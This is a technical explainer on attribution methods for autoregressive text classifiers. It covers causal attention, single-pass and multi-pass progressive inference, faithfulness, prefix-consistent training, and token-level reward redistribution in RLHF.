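# Sub-sequence attribution methods for autoregressive text classifiers

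## Text classifiers built on language models, and what an attribution is

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. It might mark film reviews as positive or negative, or file news stories under sport or business. Developers build many of today's classifiers by adapting language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. These classifiers are often accurate, but their output is a label without an explanation. One way to explain a label is an attribution, which gives each word or sentence of the input a score for how much it raised or lowered the model's output for a given class.

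### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model family still used in attribution experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 counts the space before a word as part of the word's token, so "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" after a space have different token numbers, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation shows.

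The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them by default in GPT-2) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions. For position $i$ the model computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output at $i$ is a weighted average of the values. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the standard formula, which with the positions written out is

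$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \lambda_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The important part is the condition $j \le i$. Position $i$ draws on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. This is causal attention, and it holds in every layer, so nothing that comes after position $i$ can change the vector there. Models with this property go by the names "decoder-only" and "autoregressive". Encoder models such as BERT lack it, because there every position draws on the whole text in both directions.

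To get a class out of such a model, developers add a classification head, a small extra layer that converts a vector into one number per class. They attach it at the last position, the only one with access to the entire text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, did this with the first GPT in 2018 and reached 91.3% accuracy on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, write the head as

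$$z(x) = W s(x) + b$$

where $s(x)$ is the last token's vector after the final layer, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the head learns from labelled examples. They also tried averaging the vectors of all positions. Accuracy barely moved, so the last token seems to be a good enough summary. One practical wrinkle is padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length. Hugging Face's ready-made GPT-2 classifier looks for the last token that isn't padding, and it can do so only if someone has told it which token the padding is.

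The numbers in $z$ are logits, the model's raw scores for the classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

A positive logit of 2.0 and a negative logit of 0.5 give a review an 82% probability of being positive. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while logits have no upper limit, so small effects can be harder to measure in probabilities. With the negative logit at 0, raising the positive logit from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

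### A head or a prompt

A developer can also classify text by prompting a language model with the text and a question about its category. The model then generates the label as its next word or words. This can work with no further training, or after fine-tuning (extra training on labelled examples).

Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared the two routes on patents, training five models each way. On a task with one label per patent, the best model with a head scored 0.860 on F1 (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) after training 12 million parameters, and the best label-writing model scored 0.853 after training 168 million. On a task with several labels per patent, the label-writing models scored higher, 0.819 to 0.797. Significance tests on the main pairings found no reliable difference on either task, so the choice probably depends more on cost and access than on accuracy.

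A hybrid method, *SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025), assigns each class a single token, prompts the model, and reads only the logits of those tokens at the answer slot. After fine-tuning, it scored 97.6% on IMDb, a large collection of film reviews. The method needs access to the model's logits, which some commercial services don't provide. A head requires deeper access because it takes the model's internal vectors as input. Only open-weight models expose these, so *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) fitted heads only to such models.

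For attribution, prompting a model for a label differs from adding a classification head in what can be computed before the end of the text. In the usual prompt, the label slot comes after the review, so at earlier positions the model is predicting the review's next word. A head is a separate layer that can also be applied to the vector at an earlier position.

Small fine-tuned classifiers are still worth explaining, even though much larger models exist. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted commercial models on four benchmarks, including IMDB. Prompting was less accurate or only marginally better, and at scale it cost up to a hundred times as much.

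### What an attribution is, formally

Take a classifier $f$ with $k$ classes and a text $x$ made up of $n$ features, numbered 1 to $n$. A feature is whatever unit receives a score: a token, a word or a sentence. Pick a target class $c$ and write $f_c(x)$ for its logit. An attribution is then a list of real numbers

$$\phi = (\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots, \phi_n)$$

in which $\phi_i$ is positive if feature $i$ raised the output for class $c$ and negative if it lowered it. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, set up the problem in essentially this way, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines token scores in nearly the same terms.

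The target class can be the predicted class, to explain why the model gave its answer, or the true class, to find what helped or hurt the right answer. Kariyappa and colleagues use the true class in their benchmarks and the predicted class when they examine misclassified reviews.

The definition leaves a gap, though. Raised the output compared with what? The usual answer is to compare the output with the feature present and with it absent, and this takes some vocabulary. A coalition is the set of features left in the text while the others are removed. A mask records the same thing as ones and zeros, with a one for each feature kept. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in output when $i$ joins:

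$$f_c(S \cup \{i\}) - f_c(S)$$

Suppose the whole review is "not good", and a sentiment model gives these (invented) logits for the positive class:

| Mask | Words kept | Positive logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | none | 0.0 |
| 1 0 | not | −0.2 |
| 0 1 | good | 2.0 |
| 1 1 | not good | −1.5 |

The word "good" contributes +2.0 when added to an empty text and −1.3 when added to "not", and both figures are correct. A feature among $n$ has a marginal contribution for each of the $2^{n-1}$ coalitions it could join, but an attribution gives it only one number. A method must therefore either choose one coalition or average over many. Sun describes the same limitation, noting that single-token scores cannot show that two words matter jointly, which is why some methods score pairs of words or phrases.

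### Scoring words and sentences instead of tokens

A 300-token review would get 300 scores, many of them for commas or parts of words. Kariyappa and colleagues consider that too detailed for a human reviewer, so they score sentences in two of their seven datasets, including IMDB, and words in the other five.

There are two ways to get such scores. One treats the whole group as a single feature, so that a sentence is either entirely in or entirely out. The other scores every token and then adds up or averages the scores within each group. The two methods are not equivalent. Suppose we score "not good" by subtracting the logit after removal from the original logit. Removing each word alone gives −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5 for "not" and −1.5 − (−0.2) = −1.3 for "good", for a total of −4.8. Removing both words as a group gives only −1.5.

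For Shapley values, a widely used way of averaging marginal contributions, *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the two routes agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. Sentences in a review fail the second condition, since a reviewer who hated the opening probably hated the ending, and there is no reason to expect a language model to satisfy the first. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up afterwards, and their computational argument is strong. Going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the exact calculation by a factor of $2^{45}$, which is more than ten trillion.

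Grouping can also reduce noise in the scores. Attention weights tend to be high on punctuation and special tokens. In tests on conversations with AI agents, *Tokengeist* (2026) found that, for attention-based methods, scoring whole sentences averaged out these spikes and worked better than scoring words. However, sentence scores lose detail, since a sentence that praises the acting and criticizes the script gets only one score.

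### How much access a method needs

Some attribution methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. They change the text, run the model again and compare the outputs. These methods are model-agnostic, meaning that in principle they work on any classifier. White-box methods need access to the model's internals because they use gradients (how fast the output changes as the input vectors change), attention weights or intermediate activations.

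White-box methods usually need about one extra pass through the model or less, though some need many. Model-agnostic methods are more general but require repeated runs, and Huang and Chan add that a text with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. They also caution that, in white-box methods, an attention weight does not necessarily reflect a token's contribution to the output.

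### A misread film review

Kariyappa and colleagues illustrate how this is used with a negative IMDB review that their model misclassified. The film is about Greyfriars Bobby, a famously loyal Edinburgh dog, and the reviewer is annoyed that the filmmakers cast a Westie as a Skye terrier. The review opens and ends with this complaint, but the middle fondly recalls childhood trips to Bobby's monument and an earlier Disney film, which the reviewer calls wonderful.

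The classifier, a small GPT-2 that labels about 94% of IMDB reviews correctly, gets this one wrong. A person checking its work would want to know which sentences produced the positive label and, especially, which ones counted against it. If the attribution marks the angry sentences as strongly negative, the checker knows which sentences to reread and may well overrule the label.

Kariyappa and colleagues took two negative reviews that the model had labelled positive and used each attribution method to colour sentences green if they supported the label and red if they didn't. Raw last-layer attention produced no red because attention weights are never negative. Three methods that use gradients or pass relevance scores back through the layers got the colours wrong. Kernel SHAP, an established model-agnostic method, and the two methods that Kariyappa and colleagues propose gave colours that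 matched the sentiment of each sentence.

But a human reader judged that match by deciding which sentences were negative, and the model's output had just shown that it doesn't process these reviews as a human does. The angry line about the Westie, which mentions a wonderful story, may really have pushed the model towards "positive". If so, the line should be green, and the method that coloured it red was wrong.

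Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that human judgement can't test faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people do their jobs without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

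Kariyappa and colleagues call their coloured reviews "faithful", but the colours' agreement with each sentence's sentiment is evidence only that the attributions are plausible. Evidence for faithfulness has to come from their other experiments, in which they add features back to a masked text and track the output.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition of a faithful attribution, with two conditions. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered. The first condition can be tested for any classifier. The second is hard to meet for a classifier trained only on complete reviews, because removing a sentence creates a kind of text it never trained on. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, so they would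 ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, rather than whether it is faithful.

Kariyappa and colleagues (ICML 2024) propose two methods that rely on causal attention, in which the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The head's output at any position can therefore be treated as the model's prediction for the text so far, and one run over a review gives a series of these predictions. Single-Pass Progressive Inference (SP-PI) scores each feature by the change from one prediction to the next. Multi-Pass Progressive Inference (MP-PI) collects predictions from many masked copies of the text and combines them with the regression from Kernel SHAP. Neither method needs gradients or attention weights, but both need the head's output at positions where an ordinary classifier doesn't report it.

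## Predictions read after each part of the text

SP-PI and MP-PI start from the same operation. A developer runs the classifier once on a text $x = (t_1, \ldots, t_n)$, takes the final-layer vector $s_i$ at every position, and applies the classification head to each of these vectors:

$$p_i = W s_i + b, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, n$$

Each $p_i$ is a list of $k$ logits, one per class. (Kariyappa and colleagues use the letter $p$ even though these aren't probabilities.) The last one, $p_n$, is the classifier's ordinary output, and the rest are intermediate predictions. For a 300-token review and two classes, the predictions form a table with 300 rows and two columns. If the features are words or sentences, the developer keeps only the row at the last token of each.

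Reading a prediction after each token takes little code. Hugging Face's GPT-2 classifier returns one set of logits per text, but it can also return the vectors at every position, and a developer can pass these through the classification head.

### Why each prediction is exact for the text so far

Causal attention makes $p_i$ equal to the classifier's output on the text cut off after token $i$. In every layer, attention brings position $i$ nothing from later positions, and the remaining steps work on each position separately. A run on the cut-off text therefore produces the same $s_i$. In that run $s_i$ is the last vector, which is where the classifier applies its head, so

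$$p_i = f(t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

In practice, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly. Zhang (2026) measured this in a closely related setting in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, comparing the language model Qwen3-4B when it continued from stored results for a document with the same model run from scratch. The model chose the same 24 tokens both ways, and its next-token logits differed by at most 0.02. That difference wouldn't matter for a sentence that moves a logit by 1, but an attribution of a few hundredths could be mostly rounding error.

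### Cutting the text off versus masking the rest

Kariyappa and colleagues state a weaker relation. They treat $p_i$ as an approximation to the model's output on a full-length text in which a mask token $m$ replaces everything after feature $i$:

$$p_i \approx f(x'_i), \qquad x'_i = z_i \odot x + (1 - z_i) \odot m$$

Here $z_i$ is a mask, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so a one keeps the original feature and a zero puts $m$ in its place. The masks are the rows of a lower triangular matrix of ones. With four features it is

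$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One pass thus gives predictions for $n$ of the $2^n$ possible coalitions, one per row. These are all prefixes, so no row keeps the first and fourth features while dropping the second and third.

The relation is only approximate because masking the end of a text doesn't shorten it. For the review "not good", with the mask token "..." that Kariyappa and colleagues use, $p_1$ is the model's output on "not", whereas $f(x'_1)$ is its output on "not ...". In the second case the head reads the vector at the dots, which comes from a different token at a different position. For a ten-sentence review, the masked text in the first row ends in nine masked sentences. Only the bottom row is sure to match, since it has nothing to mask.

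Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that the error can vary with the position, the length of the text and the model, but they don't measure it directly. They accept the error because the approximation connects their predictions to Kernel SHAP, which works with masked texts. A developer who uses only one unmasked pass could avoid the error by defining the removal of later features as cutting the text off, which would turn the approximation into an equality. This doesn't work for methods that need coalitions with gaps in the middle, because the missing words must be replaced or the remaining text joined together.

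### Why the extra predictions cost almost nothing

The model has to process the early positions anyway, because later positions use their keys and values, so predicting at every position only adds the work of applying the head. For GPT-2 with two classes, the head takes 2 × 768 = 1,536 multiplications per position, compared with roughly 85 million for the layers below it. Running every prefix separately would give the same predictions, but for a 300-token review it would mean processing 45,150 tokens, about 150 times as many as the review contains.

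In a bidirectional model such as BERT, the vector at position 10 already contains information from position 200, so applying the classification head there gives another prediction for the complete text. To get a prediction for only the first ten tokens, a developer must delete the others and run the model again.

### A head trained only on complete texts

Because $p_i = f(t_1, \ldots, t_i)$, an intermediate prediction is the classifier's real output on a prefix, but that output may not be sensible. In the standard set-up, developers train the head at the last token of complete texts, and the vectors in the middle of a review may be quite different from those at the end.

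In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small decoder-only model, in the standard way and measured its accuracy on the first 4 and the first 16 tokens of each text. They also trained specialist models on prefixes of exactly those lengths. On AG-News, a set of short news articles in four topics, the standard classifier got 54.4% right after 4 tokens and the specialist got 77.8%. On Newsgroups, which has 20 classes of discussion posts, the scores after 16 tokens were 9.4% and 47.3%. The prefixes therefore held a lot of information that the standard classifier didn't use. The gap was much smaller on IMDB, at 68.4% against 73.3% after 16 tokens.

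Attribution is supposed to describe the model, including its mistakes, so low accuracy isn't in itself a problem. But a change between two such predictions is hard to interpret. If the logit jumps at the fifth token, the token may matter to the classifier, or the head may just be reacting to vectors unlike any it was trained on. Kariyappa and colleagues used two ready-made classifiers and fine-tuned five others, and they don't mention training any of them on prefixes. Their IMDB attributions are for sentences, so most of the predictions come well after token 16, where the problem is probably milder. Word scores at the start of a short text are the most affected.

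### Prompts and end tokens that follow the text

Many classifiers are designed for inputs with a suffix after the text, such as a special end token or the closing part of a prompt. For example, the prompt that Maystre and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o puts the question before the text and a closing marker after it. If developers trained the head to read the vector after such a suffix, each intermediate prediction $p_i$ comes from a position before the suffix, so it is the output for an input in the wrong format.

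The fix is to append the suffix to each prefix and take the prediction at the end of the suffix. This doesn't require rerunning the prefixes, because a language model can store the keys and values it has computed in a KV cache. Under causal attention, the entries for the first $i$ positions don't depend on later positions, so after one pass over the complete text, the first $i$ entries can be reused as the cache for the prefix of length $i$.

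Zhang lists two conditions for exact reuse. The new tokens' position numbers must continue from the end of the prefix, and their attention must cover the whole prefix. The cache must also keep its precision. When Zhang compressed a cache to 8-bit numbers, only 16 of 32 generated tokens matched the original. In Hugging Face's library, GPT-2 supports this reuse through the `past_key_values` input.

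Zhang also timed it, on a laptop:

| Tokens in the prefix | Full run (seconds) | One step from the cache (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0.67 | 0.078 | 8.6 |
| 945 | 2.65 | 0.122 | 21.7 |
| 3,774 | 14.71 | 0.296 | 49.7 |

These figures give a rough estimate of attribution time, assuming that a suffix of a few tokens takes about as long as one step. A 255-token review is close to the typical length on IMDB. If it had ten sentences, it would need ten steps, which would add 0.78 seconds and slightly more than double the time of the original pass. Running the ten prefixes from scratch would take about 3.7 seconds. Scoring 200 words would take about 16 seconds with cached steps, as long as 23 full passes, so the added time is no longer small for word scores. The relative increase is smaller for long documents, since ten steps on the 3,774-token text take only a fifth as long as a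 full pass.

A developer could reduce this computation by putting all the copies of the suffix into a single run, with an attention mask that restricts each copy to itself and its own prefix. Ten copies of a five-token suffix would then add 50 tokens to the review's 255, or about 20%.

### When the deciding part comes late

Some inputs have two parts, and the label depends on how they relate. In the TrueTeacher dataset, the parts are a news article and a machine-written summary, and the task is to decide whether the summary is factually consistent with the article. The model card for Google's *TrueTeacher* classifier puts the document first and the hypothesis, which is the claim to be checked, second. Its examples pair the document "the sun is shining" with a consistent claim, that the sun is out in the sky, and an inconsistent one, that the cat is shiny.

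With that order, a causal classifier would give the same intermediate predictions throughout the document in both cases, because it reads the claim after the document. Those predictions therefore couldn't show which parts of the document support the claim. Google's model avoids this problem because it is a T5, which processes its input with a bidirectional encoder.

Kariyappa and colleagues reversed the order for their GPT-2 classifier, placing the hypothesis before the document so that each sentence of the document would change a prediction about a claim already given. The classifier reached 86.2% accuracy with this format.

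Reordering may lower accuracy, though. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy with the passage first and 54.5% with the question and answer options first, which was hardly better than with no passage. Ok and Lee attribute the loss to causal attention, because the model computes the vectors for the options before it reaches the passage, and later tokens can't update them. The gap was only 0.02 points for bidirectional encoders and 2.3 points for models with a bidirectional encoder and a causal decoder.

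They backed this up by taking the better order and blocking attention from the options to the passage, which lowered accuracy to 42.5%. Accuracy was 54.5% in the worse order, where the options can't draw on the passage either, so the intervention probably did other damage too. Still, this result and the comparison of architectures are together convincing evidence that causal attention is the main cause.

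A hypothesis placed before its document is like the answer options that Ok and Lee placed before the passage. The gap in their tests was larger for longer passages, at 6 to 7 points for passages of about 70 tokens and 21 to 25 points for passages of about 200 to 300. News articles are often longer than that. But Ok and Lee prompted their models without fine-tuning them for the task, and a classifier fine-tuned on one order can learn to work with it. Kariyappa and colleagues report no accuracy for the original order, so the effect of the change on TrueTeacher's accuracy is unknown. Ok and Lee recovered 8.2 points by repeating the options after the passage, but in attribution, predictions read partway through the document would come before the repeated text and could not use it.

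Ordinary reviews can't be reordered like this. If a review begins "I expected to hate this film" and the next sentence describes how wrong that expectation was, the first prediction may well be negative. That would be correct for the prefix but a poor guide to the opening sentence's role in the complete review.

### Training a classifier to predict from prefixes

Training can directly address only one of these problems, the untrained head. The simplest approach is to train on the correct label at every position, so that the model learns to guess "positive" from the first token of a positive review, from the first two, and so on. Maystre and colleagues call this direct cross-entropy. But the label is a noisy target for a short prefix, because most of the text that determines it hasn't appeared yet.

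Their alternative rests on a property of the true class probabilities. Write $x_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ tokens and $y$ for a class. Then

$$P(y \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{t+1}}\big[P(y \mid x_{\le t+1})\big]$$

where the average runs over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by how likely they are. UiPath's *Learning to classify sequences one token at a time*, the company's own summary of the work, puts it informally as a belief today that matches the belief one expects to hold tomorrow. Suppose that "The ending is" continues half the time with "lovely", after which 90% of reviews are positive, and half the time with "weak", after which 30% are. The probability after "The ending is" must then be 60%.

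Maystre and colleagues turn this condition into a training loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\ell = H\big[\delta_y \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le T})\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} H\big[P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{\le t+1}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le t})\big]$$

Here $H[q \,\|\, r] = -\sum_k q_k \log r_k$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed target $q$ is smallest when $r = q$, and $\delta_y$ gives probability 1 to the correct class. The target is the label for the last prediction and the model's own next prediction for every earlier one. Training holds the next prediction fixed when it is used as a target ($\theta'$ marks the fixed copy of the model's parameters). In a single text the next prediction may be well above or below the current one, but these differences average out over many texts, and the loss is smallest when each prediction equals the mean of the next predictions.

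The version they use in practice, TC-λ, blends the two kinds of target. Working backwards from $q_T = \delta_y$, the target at each earlier position is

$$q_t = \lambda\, q_{t+1} + (1 - \lambda)\, P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{\le t+1})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives direct cross-entropy, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the loss above. Values between 0.8 and 0.98 gave the best accuracy on complete texts.

The idea comes from temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that Richard Sutton described in 1988. A program learning to predict the outcome of a game, for example, corrects each prediction towards the next one instead of waiting for the result and correcting all its earlier predictions towards that. Maystre and colleagues extend the method from a single number, such as an expected reward, to a set of class probabilities. They prove an advantage in a toy problem where sequences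 pass through layers of $W$ interchangeable states. With enough data, the squared error for a state in the first layer is $W$ times smaller than with direct training, because sequences that start differently but later reach the same state share information. Real texts that start differently hardly ever reach the same state later, and Maystre and colleagues say that the theory does not strictly apply to language models.

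Their experiments cover IMDB, AG-News, Newsgroups and OHSUMED, a set of medical abstracts in 23 classes. The table shows the percentage of texts that OPT-125M classified correctly after reading 4 tokens, 16 tokens and the complete text, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | OHSUMED | Newsgroups | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label at the last token only | 16.7 / 45.0 / 80.6 | 6.5 / 9.4 / 87.9 | 56.6 / 68.4 / 94.7 | 54.4 / 78.3 / 94.8 |
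| Label at every token | 30.5 / 65.5 / 81.1 | 27.7 / 40.1 / 89.0 | 63.5 / 74.7 / 94.4 | 80.0 / 92.6 / 94.8 |
| TC-λ | 33.7 / 68.3 / 81.8 | 33.4 / 44.7 / 88.5 | 64.7 / 75.7 / 94.9 | 81.4 / 93.0 / 95.0 |

Most of the improvement on prefixes comes from including them in training. On short prefixes, TC-λ is a further 0.4 to 5.7 points more accurate than direct cross-entropy, with no noticeable increase in training time. On OHSUMED, direct cross-entropy matched TC-λ only with a model about ten times larger. On complete texts, TC-λ was 0.2 to 0.7 points more accurate than direct cross-entropy on three of the datasets and 0.5 points less accurate on Newsgroups.

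Maystre and colleagues also trained verifiers, which estimate from part of a solution to a grade-school math problem whether the final answer will be correct. The problem always comes before the solution, as the hypothesis comes before the document in Kariyappa and colleagues' format. The loss excludes positions inside the problem. After eight tokens of a solution, the TC-λ verifier distinguished correct from incorrect solutions almost 70% of the time.

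None of these experiments tests attribution, so the consequences for it are inferred. The clearest benefit would be that the head producing the intermediate predictions is trained at every position, so a jump in the logit is less likely to be an artefact. Direct cross-entropy would also bring much of this benefit. If the consistency condition holds too, the change from one prediction to the next averages zero over the possible next tokens. A score based on that change would then measure how much a word adds to what the model could already predict from the preceding text. Filler words would score close to zero, but so would a strongly positive word that the preceding text had made almost certain, which some users might not want.

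The condition applies to probabilities, but Kariyappa and colleagues subtract logits. In the ending example, the average probability stays at 60%, but the average log-odds (the positive logit minus the negative one) rises from 0.41 to 0.68. The zero average holds exactly only if the scores use probabilities.

Training on prefixes wouldn't supply a missing suffix or move a late hypothesis forward. It also covers only clean prefixes, so the masked copies in MP-PI would still differ from the training data. A developer who is about to train a classifier anyway loses little by including prefixes, but training produces a new classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing one has already made.

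## Single-pass scoring from consecutive predictions

SP-PI turns the series of intermediate predictions into an attribution by subtraction. Write $p_i^c$ for the target class's logit at the last token of feature $i$. The feature's score is

$$\phi_i = p_i^c - p_{i-1}^c$$

A sentence that takes the positive logit from 0.4 to 1.9 therefore scores +1.5.

The scores add up to the total change in the logit:

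$$\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n = \big(p_1^c + \dots + p_n^c\big) - \big(p_0^c + \dots + p_{n-1}^c\big) = p_n^c - p_0^c$$

Every prediction from $p_1^c$ to $p_{n-1}^c$ appears in both brackets and cancels, so the scores add up to the whole change in the prediction. Kariyappa and colleagues call this property local accuracy. It would hold for any series of numbers, even random ones, so it isn't evidence that the individual scores are right.

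Because the intermediate logits cancel, the token scores in a sentence add up to the logit at its end minus the logit just before it starts. A developer therefore gets the same result by scoring the sentence as one feature or by adding up its token scores.

### The prediction before the first word

Kariyappa and colleagues use $p_0$ in their formula and proof without defining it. Running the model over the text doesn't produce it, because the model has no position before the first token, so the developer has to choose a value. This choice affects only the first feature's score, $\phi_1$. Raising $p_0$ by 1 lowers $\phi_1$ by 1, which can change its sign.

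The simplest starting value is zero. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, because adding the same number to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit of zero has no fixed meaning. Another option is the model's output on a text with every feature masked. This fits Kariyappa and colleagues' reading of $p_i$ as a prediction with the later features masked, but it takes an extra run and depends on the mask token. A developer could also use the average logit over the training texts. The first score then measures how far the opening moved the model's output from that average.

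If a prompt precedes the text, the prediction at the end of the prompt is a natural starting value $p_0$. In the TrueTeacher format, the hypothesis comes before the document, so the prediction after the hypothesis can serve as $p_0$ for scoring the document's sentences.

### A three-word review

Suppose a review reads "Never dull, moving", with each word as one feature, and a sentiment model gives these (invented) logits for the positive class:

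| Text read so far | Positive logit | Score of the newest word |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| never dull | +1 | +2 |
| never dull, moving | +3 | +2 |

The scores add up to 3, as they should. The score for "moving" looks sensible, but the other two are odd. "Dull" is an insult and "never" turns it into a compliment, yet "never" scores −1 and "dull" scores +2.

The credit has gone to the word that completes the phrase. The logit falls after "never" because that word often begins a criticism, such as "never funny" or "never again". It rises after "dull" because the completed phrase is praise. Both scores correctly describe how the output changed at that point, but they don't measure the words' roles in the finished review. Deleting "never" because of its −1 would leave "dull, moving", which probably wouldn't make the prediction more positive.

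Treating "never dull" as one feature gives it a score of +1, which is much more reasonable. Scoring by sentence therefore avoids the problem when the phrase falls inside one sentence, but not when one sentence changes the meaning of another.

### What a fixed order does to the scores

The oddity arises because the SP-PI score of any feature $i$ depends only on the text up to and including $i$. Two reviews that open with the same three sentences get the same scores for those sentences, even if one later praises the film and the other mocks it.

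As a result, the first of several redundant cues can receive most of the score. Take the review "Wonderful. Superb." and suppose that either word alone gives a positive logit of 2.5 and both together give 2.8. With $p_0 = 0$, SP-PI gives "wonderful" 2.5 and "superb" 0.3. If the order were reversed, "superb" would get 2.5. In a long review where the prediction stabilizes early, the closing sentences may all score close to zero even though they would have produced the same label by themselves.

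A late reversal has the opposite effect. In "A masterpiece, according to its director", the logit might climb to +3 after "masterpiece" and end at −0.5. SP-PI then gives the last four words a total of −3.5, and "a masterpiece" keeps its +3. In the full review, "a masterpiece" is part of the joke and may well push the model towards "negative", but its score comes from predictions made before the model read the last four words.

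Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that using a single coalition per feature makes SP-PI's scores worse than Shapley values, which average over every order in which the features could be added. On most datasets in their benchmarks, SP-PI still beat other methods that need a similar amount of compute.

A fixed order is a disadvantage when explaining the label of a finished text. It makes more sense when explaining an answer written by a language model, because the model makes its decisions in the same order as the text.

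### Rewards for individual tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with people's judgements of which is better, and use them to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a head that outputs one number, so it works like a classifier with a single logit. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer $y^w$ to answer $y^l$ for prompt $x$ is

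$$\sigma\big(R(x, y^w) - R(x, y^l)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's output at the end of an answer and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a log-odds into a probability. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual set-up assigns the whole score to the last token and zero to the others, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The algorithm has to infer from many examples which of several hundred tokens were responsible for the score. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

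Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, address it with the same subtraction as SP-PI. The reward for token $t$ is

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. The reward model needs no changes, because its head can produce an output at every position. Their illustration is the question of whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse. The answer begins with "Yes" and then restates the claim in full, and in their diagram "Yes" gets the largest reward. That is the first of several redundant cues taking the credit, but here it seems right. The language model committed itself when it chose "Yes" with only the prompt in front of it, and the words that followed were much easier choices.

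The rewards add up by the same cancellation:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \tilde r_t = R(x, y) - R(x, \varnothing)$$

The leftover term $R(x, \varnothing)$ is the reward model's output for the prompt with no answer, and it corresponds to $p_0$. Li and colleagues say in places that the token rewards sum to the original score, which is true only if this term is zero. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, writes down the same differences and assumes that an empty answer has zero reward.

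### Why the best policy stays the same

When the rewards in reinforcement learning are changed, the model may learn to collect the new ones in a way that nobody wanted. In theory, RED avoids this problem because $R(x, \varnothing)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so subtracting it leaves the gap between answers unchanged. If two answers score 0.8 and 0.3 and the prompt alone scores 0.5, their totals become 0.3 and −0.2, and the better answer is still ahead by 0.5.

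This is an instance of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Let $s$ be the state before an action and $s'$ the state after it. Shaping adds

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each action, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In RED the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $\Phi$ is the reward model's output on it, and $\gamma$ is 1. The original reward for an ordinary token is zero, so the shaped reward is just the difference between two outputs. At the last token, if $\Phi$ is zero once the answer is finished, the shaped reward is $R(x, y) + 0 - R(x, y_{\le T-1})$, which is again RED's formula.

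Now let $Q(s, a)$ be the total reward that the model can expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on $a$, so the best next token is still the best, and the best policy (rule for choosing tokens) is unchanged. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that adding a term that depends only on the preceding text also leaves the average policy update during training unchanged.

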